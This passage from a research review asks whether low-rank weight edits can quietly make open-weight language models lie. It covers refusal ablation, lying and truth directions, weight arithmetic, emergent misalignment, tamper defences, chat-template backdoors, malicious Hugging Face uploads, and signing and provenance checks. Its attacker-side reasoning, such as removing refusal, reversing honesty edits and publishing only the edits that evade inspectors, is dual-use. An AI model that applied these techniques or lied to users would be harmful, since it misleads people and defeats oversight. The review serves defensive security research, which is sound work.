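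Activation addition, which adds a fixed vector after a layer, is the same as changing that layer's output bias, but many models, including Llama, have no such bias. More generally, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves that editing a layer's weights changes only what the layer adds to the residual stream, while steering (pushing the activations along a direction) acts on the sum of that addition and everything already in the stream. A steering result is therefore only suggestive evidence about weight edits until someone converts the steering into a weight edit.

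An edit of this kind tends to stay in the weights even if its effect on behaviour fades. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that later fine-tuning sometimes reversed much of the change in behaviour, but restored on average only 0.4% of the direction's original strength in the weights, and never more than 2%.

### Refusal in 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues studied refusal in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute candidate directions at every layer and at several token positions just before the reply. They kept the candidate whose removal most reduced refusals, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it barely changed other answers. They measured the change in other answers with KL divergence, a measure of how far two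 models' next-token probabilities differ, and set a limit of 0.1.

Before the edit, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing a single direction made refusals rare. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the weight edit succeeded 78 to 84% of the time with three Qwen models. With Llama-2 70B, it succeeded 4.4% of the time under the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) and 62.9% of the time without it. Editing a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5.

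General knowledge scores barely changed. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. This drop is a loss of accuracy, and Arditi and colleagues point out that many of the questions concern misinformation and conspiracies, where refusal is also a factor.

Later work has shown that refusal is less simple than this. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that ablation was less reliable and did more damage in four reasoning models.

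Even the original result is weak evidence about honesty. Refusal is a convenient target because whether a chat model refuses is usually settled in its first few words, and refusals use stock phrases. Removing refusal also only lets the model give information it already has, whereas lying requires it to produce a false answer that a user would believe.

### Lying and truth as directions

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that produce lies. When they told the model to lie but switched off just 12 of its 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention layers), its rate of false answers fell to about the rate of its honest mistakes.

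They then derived a lying direction for each of six middle layers from 200 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt elicited a true statement and the other an untrue one. When told to lie, the model still answered honestly 20% of the time. Steering the model towards honesty raised this rate to 60%, and steering it towards lying lowered the rate to 0%.

Steering along these directions can therefore cause a model to lie more or less often. But the model was told to lie in all of these runs. The change from 20% to 0% shows that steering can make a model follow that instruction more consistently, which is much weaker evidence than making it lie in response to a plain question. Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, suggest that moderate steering doesn't make a model lie without being told to. Steering towards lying at half strength lowered the model's score from 61.3% to 57.1%.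 Some of the lost answers may have been lies and others the result of general damage to the model's performance, but most of the correct answers remained correct.

Huan and colleagues also had the model play a salesperson trying to sell a product with known drawbacks to a buyer over three rounds of conversation. This is closer to deception in real use because the incentive to lie was implicit. Steering towards dishonesty generally lowered honesty and raised sales scores, and it still raised sales scores when the salesperson was already at its most dishonest.

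*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) tested steering on the MASK benchmark, which pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. Steering many layers, most strongly at a chosen depth and more weakly on either side, made six of seven models more honest than no steering or steering at one layer. The result extends the evidence beyond direct orders to lie, but it only covers making models more honest.

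The nearest anyone comes to ablating truth itself is Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*. They showed five Qwen and Gemma models simple statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and let them answer only "Yes" or "No". The models were almost always right. Removing a single direction at every layer and token flipped 98.6 to 100% of the correct answers. On 200 unrelated instructions the KL divergence averaged between 0.026 and 0.045, well under Arditi and colleagues' limit. (The larger models had several independent directions that worked about as well.)

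Because this was full directional ablation, an editor could write it exactly into the weights of a model of standard design, with a rank-one change per matrix. It also worked on plain questions with no instruction to lie. However, Yu and colleagues scored ablation only on true statements, where the wrong answer is always "No", so an edit that simply pushed the model towards "No" would have scored just as well. The forced one-word answers also don't show whether the model could lie in a paragraph of its own. The unrelated instructions were unlikely to raise factual disputes, so the low divergence doesn't show whether ablation affects answers to factual questions on other subjects.

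*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a narrower kind of removal in free text, as a check on its method. For each of 116 questions that Minerva-7B answered correctly, the experimenters removed the direction of the correct answer's token. The answer disappeared in 99 cases, compared with 3 when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote the right sentence except for the name. However, each question needed its own direction, and a permanent edit of this kind would probably make the model avoid the removed word in every context.

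Some evidence also suggests that adding or subtracting a direction does not always control honesty. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) found a direction that identified deceptive answers well, even across model families, scoring 0.933 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But adding it to honest runs produced incoherent text rather than lies in all eight trials, and subtracting it from deceptive runs did not restore the truth in any of eight trials. These trials are too few to overturn the positive results, but they show that a direction can detect lies well but be useless for causing them, so an attacker has to test each direction by steering with it.

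### A weight edit that makes models more honest

Nearly all of this evidence comes from changes made at run time. The clearest test of a permanent honesty edit is *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), which changed the weights of five models so that they would resist orders to lie.

Their method starts from pairs of prompts that ask for a false or a true answer to the same question. One version uses just 25 questions. For each matrix, they measure how active each input is under the two kinds of prompt, and they count an input as linked to lying if it is more than about 2.7 times as active when the prompt asks for a false answer. They score each weight by multiplying its size by a weighted difference between the two activity levels. They then shrink, delete or reverse the signs of the top 4% of weights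 in each matrix, depending on what works best on a validation set. The edit is sparse because it leaves 96% of the weights unchanged, but the method does not limit the edit's rank.

They tested the models on the part of LIARS' BENCH, a benchmark for lie detectors, where the system prompt instructs the model to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if it contradicted what the unedited model said when asked plainly. The reported average honest rate rose from 63.0% to 84.9%, compared with 78.7% for run-time steering. The rates listed for the five models average 62.6% and 87.2%, but this discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, rising from 31.0% to 87.7%.

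The edit mostly changed the models' obedience. It had no effect on lies that a model tells because it has an incentive to, and it made four of the models less willing to write false statements for legitimate purposes such as fiction. A separate edit, built to stop Llama from obeying orders to produce sexist content, also made it more honest under orders to lie, although no lying prompts were used to build the edit. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude that part of what they removed is a shared mechanism for following such orders.

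### Can an honesty edit run backwards?

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested whether reversing a small edit that makes a model more honest would make it less honest. In Llama-3.1-8B, they multiplied the selected weights by four instead of weakening them. Lying rose by about 12 points, but the model also lost 7 points of accuracy on neutral questions and got worse at predicting ordinary text (its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by a factor of 1.2).

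They judged the edit less effective than asking the model to lie, and so not much use for producing deception. That comparison is fair for someone who controls the prompt, but a person who publishes tampered weights for strangers to run doesn't, and would have to compare the edit with leaving the model unchanged. By that standard, twelve points is a real effect, but the edit is clumsy, and the damage to accuracy would probably show up in routine testing.

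The way the method picks weights plausibly explains the weak result. It selects inputs that are much more active when a prompt asks for a falsehood. The original edit reduces lying by shrinking the influence of those inputs, which matters a great deal when the prompt asks for a lie. On an ordinary question the inputs are fairly inactive, so an attacker who multiplies their influence by four may achieve little.

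Whether other honesty edits can be reversed depends on their form. An attacker can reverse steering by flipping its sign, and Huan and colleagues showed effects in both directions. Ablation has no sign to flip, so an attacker who knows how to remove a lying direction still has to find a truth direction to remove instead. The evidence supports testing reversal for each method, but one reversed edit on one model is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. The 12 points came from a team that was trying to make models honest and had no reason to tune the reversed edit.

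### Adding and subtracting whole fine-tunes

An attacker could also get a direction from fine-tuning, this time in the space of weights instead of activations. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes how to do this by training two copies of a model. One learns from answers written under a system prompt that asks for some trait, and the other from answers written under a prompt that asks for its opposite. The training data leaves the prompts out, so each copy learns to show its trait unasked. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives a vector w, and the editor adds a multiple of it to the original weights θ:

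θ′ = θ + kw

A positive k strengthens the trait and a negative k weakens it. The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two copies learned in common, such as the format of the answers. Both copies use LoRA. If each adapter has rank r, w has rank at most 2r in each matrix, so the edit is low-rank as long as r is small.

The experiments on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, bear most directly on honesty. A sycophantic answer is a lie by MASK's definition if the model represents the opposite as true. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on questions unlike the training data. Weight arithmetic did better, especially at changing an answer's content and not just its tone. It also helped with models trained on arithmetic problems where the user's suggested answer was always right. Such models learn to agree with the user, which leads to errors when the suggestion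 is wrong.

In another experiment, the method also worked in a harmful direction, pushing models towards unethical options. It avoids two of the problems with the reversed honesty edit, because the change is low-rank and the trait appears without an order in the prompt. It is unclear how noticeable its side effects are, since the only checks for them were narrow multiple-choice tests. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) used the same method to make models refuse harmful requests, and found that they almost always refused more harmless requests than models whose edit was restricted to the relevant parts of the network. If dishonesty spread beyond its target in the same way, users would notice.

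### Low rank and the spread of bad behaviour

Emergent misalignment raises a similar worry about spread. In the insecure-code experiments of *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, the 32-billion-parameter model's share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. The smaller models stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

Those experiments also tie the behaviour to a direction. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But steering a model away from it during training on the same advice had the opposite of the intended effect, raising misaligned answers from about 24% to about 50%.

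The size threshold may be specific to insecure code, where the harm is hidden. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a single rank-one adapter on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with openly risky financial advice, and the model gave misaligned answers much more often. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model from further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, retraining on risky advice misaligned the model again. A rank-one adapter can therefore change a model's general behavior, but the size and permanence of the change can depend on superficial features of the data.

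Misalignment is also broader than dishonesty. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured deception and sycophancy separately from six other behaviours in eight open-weight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. We therefore can't tell from a rate of 10.4% how many of the bad answers were lies.

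### Dishonesty about one subject only

Directional ablation alone can't make a model lie about one company while leaving it honest about everything else. The formula fixes v as Wᵀr, so the edit affects any input that would have made the matrix write along r, whatever the subject. An attacker would have to choose v separately, so that the edit affects only inputs about the company.

Each half of that design has some support. ROME finds a v that responds to one subject, and Huan and colleagues found directions that make lying more or less likely. Combining them is difficult because ROME's u encodes one specific answer, while an honesty direction would have to work on whatever the user asks. The change would also have to be strong enough to make the model lie without an instruction in the prompt, which Huan and colleagues did not show, yet weak enough to keep the text coherent. In Nyoma's trials,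 the text became garbled.

Fine-tuning may be the easier route. An attacker could repeat Vaugrante and colleagues' training with a small LoRA adapter, or use weight arithmetic with misleading answers on one subject and honest answers on all others. Both would require only small changes to published methods.

None of these studies shows that a low-rank edit can make a model lie believably about one subject while answering normally on the rest. To show this, an experimenter would have to make an edit of known low rank to an open-weight model and get this pattern of answers to plain questions. The experimenter would also have to show from the model's activations that it still represented the truth, since otherwise the edit might only have planted false beliefs.

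## The case that quiet, targeted tampering is harder than it looks

A sceptic can accept all the results so far and still doubt that one edit could make a model repeat a chosen falsehood, however a user phrases the question, without causing other noticeable changes. Most of the evidence for this doubt comes from abliteration, because people have applied it to far more models than any edit aimed at honesty.

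### Removing refusal changes other behaviour

Publishers of abliterated models usually say the edit removes only refusals. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this claim with a task that gave the models nothing to refuse. The model plays the research director of an investment fund. It reads a fixed set of analysts' notes and a debate about one company, bets on whether the share price will rise or fall, states its confidence, and gives the best argument against its own decision.

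The experiment compared the official versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B with abliterated copies from a single publisher, huihui-ai. All four models saw identical prompts about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks and answered each prompt five times. The official models never refused in 10,800 combined decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove, and any change in the copies was a side effect.

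The abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both gaps also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so they weren't just a reaction to a rising market. On a scale from 0 to 1, average stated confidence fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen. Although Gemma's average hardly changed, the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Both abliterated models also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they criticised their own decisions.

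Because the signs are opposite, an attacker who measures a side effect on one model could guess wrongly about the next. The evidence covers only one task in one language, though, and huihui-ai's exact procedure isn't public, so some of the changes may come from something other than standard ablation. Of the predictions Fafuła made in advance, the one about a shift towards optimism held, but another, about very low confidence scores, failed.

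Other work has found different side effects. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), abliteration lowered a model's TruthfulQA score by 7.1 points, while its scores on three tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction-following changed by at most one point. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing the refusal direction made five models better at detecting that an experimenter had inserted a concept into their activations, while removing a random direction of the same size mostly did not. Young (2025) compared four abliteration tools in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* and found that the change in a model's score on school mathematics problems ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model.

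Narrow fine-tuning can also change behaviour outside its target. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task to look for a run that learned the task equally well without the broader misbehaviour, but found no strong example. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests in one area, such as cybersecurity, and saw misalignment in other areas.

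Dishonesty in particular seems to spread easily. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that open-weight models fine-tuned on misaligned examples became less honest on the MASK benchmark. According to the summary in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), training data containing as little as 1% misaligned examples lowered honest behaviour by over 20%. This would make it harder for an attacker to confine a model's dishonesty to one subject, though it would help one who wants the model to be dishonest about everything.

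The size of this spread is uncertain. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that emergent misalignment scores shift substantially when a different judge or threshold rates the same answers. Including good behaviour on other subjects in the training data, as Vaugrante and colleagues did, is a known way to limit the spread. Abliteration has no such protection, so its side effects are a poor guide to those of an edit designed to be narrow.

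### The same edit works on one model and fails on another

Arditi and colleagues' results came from models released by mid-2024. The developer of a newer method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), has reported that removing a direction often fails on the latest models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family.

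The direction-based methods made changes of rank one to six in each matrix. ARA fits a rank-50 change to each matrix without looking for a direction, moving the outputs for harmful prompts towards those for harmless ones. For each model and method, an automatic search tried 100 settings and kept the one with the fewest refusals among those that barely changed the model's first word on harmless prompts (a KL divergence of at most 0.1). An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used.

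The table shows how many percentage points more often the newer model refused than the older one.

| Older and newer release | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
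| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based edits, the change ranged from about −1 to +37 points. Newer models were therefore not generally harder to edit, and which method worked better varied by model family. Many of the differences may be noise, since repeating the search with a different random seed typically moved a result by about 9 points, but the increase for OLMo was clearly larger than that.

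One direction-based method left OLMo-2 refusing 3.6% of the prompts and Olmo-3.1 refusing 65.0%. The simplest method did not reduce refusals on Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of the prompts before the edit and 90.1% after. Part of the reason is that the Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output, which calls for an adjusted edit. Adjusting another direction-based method in this way lowered Gemma-4-31B's refusals by 19.9 points, but the adjusted edit lowered the model's average performance on capability tests by 21.4 points.

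An attacker therefore can't assume that a published recipe will work on a new model. That makes a widespread attack with one tool less likely, but it doesn't protect any particular model. In the same study, the models that looked resistant had mostly resisted one search with a fixed budget. Young also tested eight abliterated models that other people had published, and four of them refused less often than the best result of the 100-trial searches on the same model. The public version of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% for the best search result, and its average capability was within a point of the original's.

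### Honesty may be many directions

A more basic doubt is whether the model contains any single thing for an honesty edit to change. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones. They used five kinds of truth: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (such as facts about a novel's characters) and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

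The probes failed on two kinds of lying. In the sycophantic cases, the model dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the "expectation-inverted" cases, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction. The probes scored about 0.55 on these cases, barely above the chance level of 0.5. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted cases scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rate false statements as more truthful than true ones.

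Yet a single probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that some directions separate truth from falsehood for every kind of statement, some work for a few kinds, and some work for only one. They found a direction that worked on every kind, removed it from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. This gave them several general directions at right angles to one another, and after removing these they still found directions specific to each kind.

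This makes it harder to turn a model dishonest with one rank-one change per matrix. Removing one truth direction leaves others that carry much of the same information. A direction learned from simple facts may also have little to do with the way a model lies to please a user.

A general direction may not control the model's answers at all. Ying and colleagues added directions to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B as it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a plausible wrong answer. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, an increase of about 5% in the ratio. The general direction was also meant to make the model more truthful, but it lowered the logarithm by 0.07, a decrease of about 7% in the ratio. The intervention mostly changed how strongly the model favoured answers it already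 preferred. Like Nyoma's direction, which identified lies well but could not produce them, the general direction seems more useful for detection than for control.

Further training can also move these directions. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. An edit that an attacker develops on a base model may have a different effect on the chat model most people use.

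But part of the result helps the attacker. If specific directions steer better than general ones, someone who wants lies about one subject has less need for a general one, though each "specific" direction here covers a whole kind of truth or dataset, which is much broader than one company or drug. The steering was also gentle and at a single layer, whereas Yu and colleagues flipped nearly all the correct yes-or-no answers by removing a truth direction at every layer. The spectrum result is therefore strong evidence against a simple, general way to turn off honesty, but only weak evidence that a narrow edit would be hard. It has little bearing on ROME, which doesn't use a truth direction.

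### Weights that resist editing

Before releasing a model, developers could also try to make it harder to alter. Nearly all the methods so far protect refusal. Some simulate an attack during training, so that the model learns to keep refusing when part of its refusal mechanism is missing. Others interfere with the attacker's measurements. Among the published results that Young reviews, training against ablation cut ablation's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%, and planting decoy directions cut the success rate of an automated attack on the chat version from 88.7% to 18%.

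Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, uses low-rank edits for defence. The method changes the matrices that write the refusal signal into the residual stream so that they write a random vector instead. It then adjusts the matrices that read from the stream so that the model still refuses as before. An attacker who compares activations on harmful and harmless prompts then finds a much fainter signal. On Llama-3-8B the protection was partial, and the defence lowered the general knowledge score by less than half a point. On Gemma-2-9B the improvement was much larger, but ablation still did considerable damage to refusal, and the defence itself lowered the mathematics score from 56% to 34%. Truong notes that the method is useless if the attacker already has a copy of the unprotected weights, so it can't help models that are already public.

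TamperBench tested defences more severely. Hossain and colleagues included five published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defences among their 21 models, and applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. For each combination of model and attack, they searched over 40 settings for the most harmful result that left the model's general knowledge mostly intact.

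No defence held up against the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Of the published versions, the one trained with TAR did best, lowering the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its knowledge score before any attack was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Four of the seven defences that Hossain and colleagues applied themselves left average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Defences did better against a weak attack of at most 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. After tuning, one defence cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore be worth having against accidents and half-hearted attempts.

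These results concern refusal, and only some kinds of attack. Of TamperBench's nine attacks, eight were forms of fine-tuning and one changed activations at run time, so the benchmark provides little evidence about direct edits such as ROME. It also measures whether an attacker can remove a safeguard, whereas a deceptive edit adds a falsehood. Deceptive edits may be harder to defend against in principle. ROME performs the same calculation whether the new fact is true or false, so weights that resisted false facts would probably resist corrections too, and people download open weights partly to change them.

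### Easier ways to make a model mislead people

Even if a quiet edit is possible, an attacker may not need one. Someone who runs a chatbot can instruct the model to mislead its users. Someone who distributes model files can alter the chat template, a small program in the file that formats each conversation before the model processes it. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, did this to 18 models without changing their weights. When the trigger appeared, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Without the trigger, accuracy hardly changed. This method was more reliable than anything in the ROME experiments on newer models, which gives attackers a good reason to prefer it.

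A template is readable text, though, so anyone with the official version can compare the two. An operator can replace it, as Fafuła did after finding that the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled the prompt. An edit to the weights would survive that replacement. An attacker who expects people to check the template, or whose targets use their own templates, still has a reason to edit the weights.

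Ordinary fine-tuning is also easier than calculating a precise edit, and it can cover a whole subject at once. Much of it uses LoRA, which makes it a low-rank edit too, so these advantages are hardly an argument against low-rank tampering. They mainly suggest that inspectors should expect trained adapters more often than hand-calculated rank-one changes.

A subtler objection is that fine-tuning might not produce real deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that naively training a model to lie may teach it a simple reflex rather than a deceptive strategy. This matters for building a lie detector, because a reflex may not leave the internal signs that the detector looks for. Either way, a patient who asks about two drugs can still get the wrong answer.

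### Cases outside research

A limited search of public reports up to early December 2026 found no case of anyone outside research editing a model's weights to make it deceive people. PoisonGPT was a demonstration by a security company. The real attacks in these reports used model files to deliver harmful code or commands.

The closest case involves altered templates. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that two of the files had a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer remotely attached after the weights. A later update to their templates made the model begin every reply with a command to unpack and run that program.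 The other three told AI coding agents to download and run a script. These models misled their users in a loose sense, but the attacker did it through the template and wanted control of the machine.

Other cases had even less to do with a model's output. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a wave of fake copies of Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. One of the most popular copies contained no neural network. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) covers a fake Llama model that an AI agent published in November 2026. Its files stole passwords and other credentials.

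The sceptic can fairly take this as evidence about motives. Attackers can profit quickly from stolen credentials and mined coins, but they profit from a false answer only if the right person believes it and acts on it. This is much weaker evidence that no deceptive edits exist, because a scanner can recognise malicious code but not a falsehood in the weights. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that the safetensors file format prevents a model file from running hidden code when someone loads it, but does not prevent malicious behaviour in the model itself.

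The cases also show that it is easy to get people to download a tampered model. All five of Düzgün's malicious models were advertised as uncensored. The most popular, with 1,488 downloads, had both "Huihui" and "abliterated" in its name, so its users were looking for a model that a stranger had modified.

### How little an attacker needs

The sceptics' evidence consists mostly of averages, but an attacker can pick the best case. After ROME edits, for example, models repeated specialist falsehoods under an alternative wording only 16% of the time. Suppose an attacker would accept any one of 20 such falsehoods, each with an independent 16% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or about 97%. Real attempts on the same model would not be independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but the attacker can also vary the model, the layer and the method. Failed attempts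 matter little because the attacker can test each version in private and publish only the best.

Side effects protect users only if somebody measures them. To detect a shift as large as the abliterated Qwen's 7.4 points, an inspector would need roughly 700 independent decisions from each model, assuming that about half of the bets are on a rise and accepting an 80% chance of detection. The inspector would also need the original model and a reason to ask about shares. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on hidden behaviour in AI agents, uses a threat model that is probably closer to ordinary practice, in which users choose a model by its benchmark scores and neither inspect the weights nor try to provoke bad behaviour. Users who do check may learn little, since Tanveer's scanner labelled all 17 clean models in its development set suspicious.

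This reply works best for a single false fact, where the attacker may want only one wrong answer. It is weaker when the model must lie about a whole subject over long conversations, because the attacker then needs many successes in a row and each question gives the user another chance to notice a contradiction.

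## The case for checksums, signatures and provenance

An edit that hardly shows in a model's behaviour can still be easy to detect in its file. If the file should be an exact copy of one the developer released, an inspector can detect any edit, whatever its subject, rank or size, just by checking whether the two files are identical.

### What a hash detects

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a checksum or digest. SHA-256, a common choice for model files, gives 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single bit of the input produces an unrelated value. For example, the letters "b" and "c" differ by one bit in the standard text encoding, but the SHA-256 value of "b" begins with 3e23e816 and that of "c" begins with 2e7d2c03.

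The hash function works the same way on a 16-gigabyte weight file, so a rank-one edit, a merged LoRA adapter or a single altered weight gives the file a new hash. Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hash values, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that matches a given one. An attacker who kept making harmless extra changes to an edited model, hoping to match the original's hash, would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits.

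A hash mismatch shows that two files differ, but not where they differ or whether the difference matters. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash.

### Where the expected value comes from

Anyone who publishes a tampered model can publish its hash too. The misspelled account in PoisonGPT could have listed a correct SHA-256 value for the edited model, and everyone who checked would have found a match. The comparison is useful only if the expected value comes from somewhere the attacker couldn't change, such as the developer's website or a record the inspector made earlier.

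The site that hosts the model may not be a safe place to keep its hash. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face apparently left public models untouched, but an intruder who could replace a model could probably also replace a hash stored beside it.

A digital signature reduces this problem. The developer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Only the private key can produce a valid signature for a file, and anyone with the public key can check it. The host can store the signature without being able to forge one. Users still have to get the public key from a trustworthy source, but they can do it once per developer instead of once per file.

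### How the OpenSSF format works

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format the tool uses.

The tool computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that one signature is better than many because a model can consist of dozens of files, and a user would otherwise have to fetch and check a signature for each. Because the manifest has a separate hash for each file, the tool can compute the hashes in parallel and a user can check only the files they need.

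The signature is detached, meaning it sits in its own file and leaves the model's files unchanged. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, this file has three layers. The innermost is the manifest, the next holds the manifest and its signature, and the outermost adds what a user needs to verify them, such as a certificate.

To verify a model, the user's copy of the tool checks the manifest's signature and the signer's identity, then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. Any mismatch makes verification fail. CoSAI recommends verifying right after the download and again just before loading the model, since someone could alter the files in between.

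The identity check matters because an attacker can sign a tampered model with their own key, and the signature will be valid. The user has to tell the tool whose signature to accept. For example, IBM's instructions for its Granite models require the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's login service. A fake model would still pass the check if the user copied the expected identity from the fake model's page.

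### Short-lived keys and a public log

Private keys can leak, and anyone who obtains one can sign models in its owner's name until people stop trusting the key. Developers can avoid keeping a long-lived key by using Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the procedure. The developer, or the automated system that trains the model, proves its identity through an ordinary login protocol. A certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a signing key and lasts only long enough to sign one model.

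The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the developer publishes proof of the log entry with the model. This lets users verify the signature after the certificate has expired. The log can also help the company catch insiders, because an employee who signs an edited model in the company's name leaves a public record. It doesn't prevent the signing, so it helps only if somebody at the company watches for unauthorised entries.

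### Why the manifest has to cover more than weights

A user who checks only the weights can still end up with a model that misleads people. The tokenizer converts text into tokens, so an altered one could give the model different words from those the user typed. Fogel and colleagues' experiments showed that an altered chat template can also mislead people.

Düzgün explains that GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights. A hash of the complete file would therefore detect a changed template, as well as anything hidden after the last block of weights, where one attacker put a Windows trojan. A hash of only the numbers inside the file would miss both. Models in the safetensors format usually keep the template in a separate file, so a hash of the weight files would miss a change to it.

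Configuration files and code need the same protection. ThreatRoundup reports that in the fake Llama model of November 2026, a setting in the configuration file directed the loading software to hostile Python files. If a user had allowed the model to run its own code, those files would have run before the software read any weights. The same account later published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Code of this kind could also change a model's activations as it runs, so it could carry out the run-time version of an honesty edit.

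### Names that change owners

Software usually fetches a model by its publisher's name and the model's name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that this isn't safe even when both names are spelled correctly. After a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old address.

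Model transfers made the problem harder to notice. If a company bought another and moved its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirected requests from the old address to the new one. Once someone else registered the old name, the redirect stopped working, and software that still used the old address received the new owner's model with no interruption for its users.

Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, whose catalogues included models from publishers that had left Hugging Face. It registered an abandoned name for each service and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to its own servers. Deploying the models gave the researchers access to the systems that ran them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began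 scanning daily for models whose publishers had disappeared.

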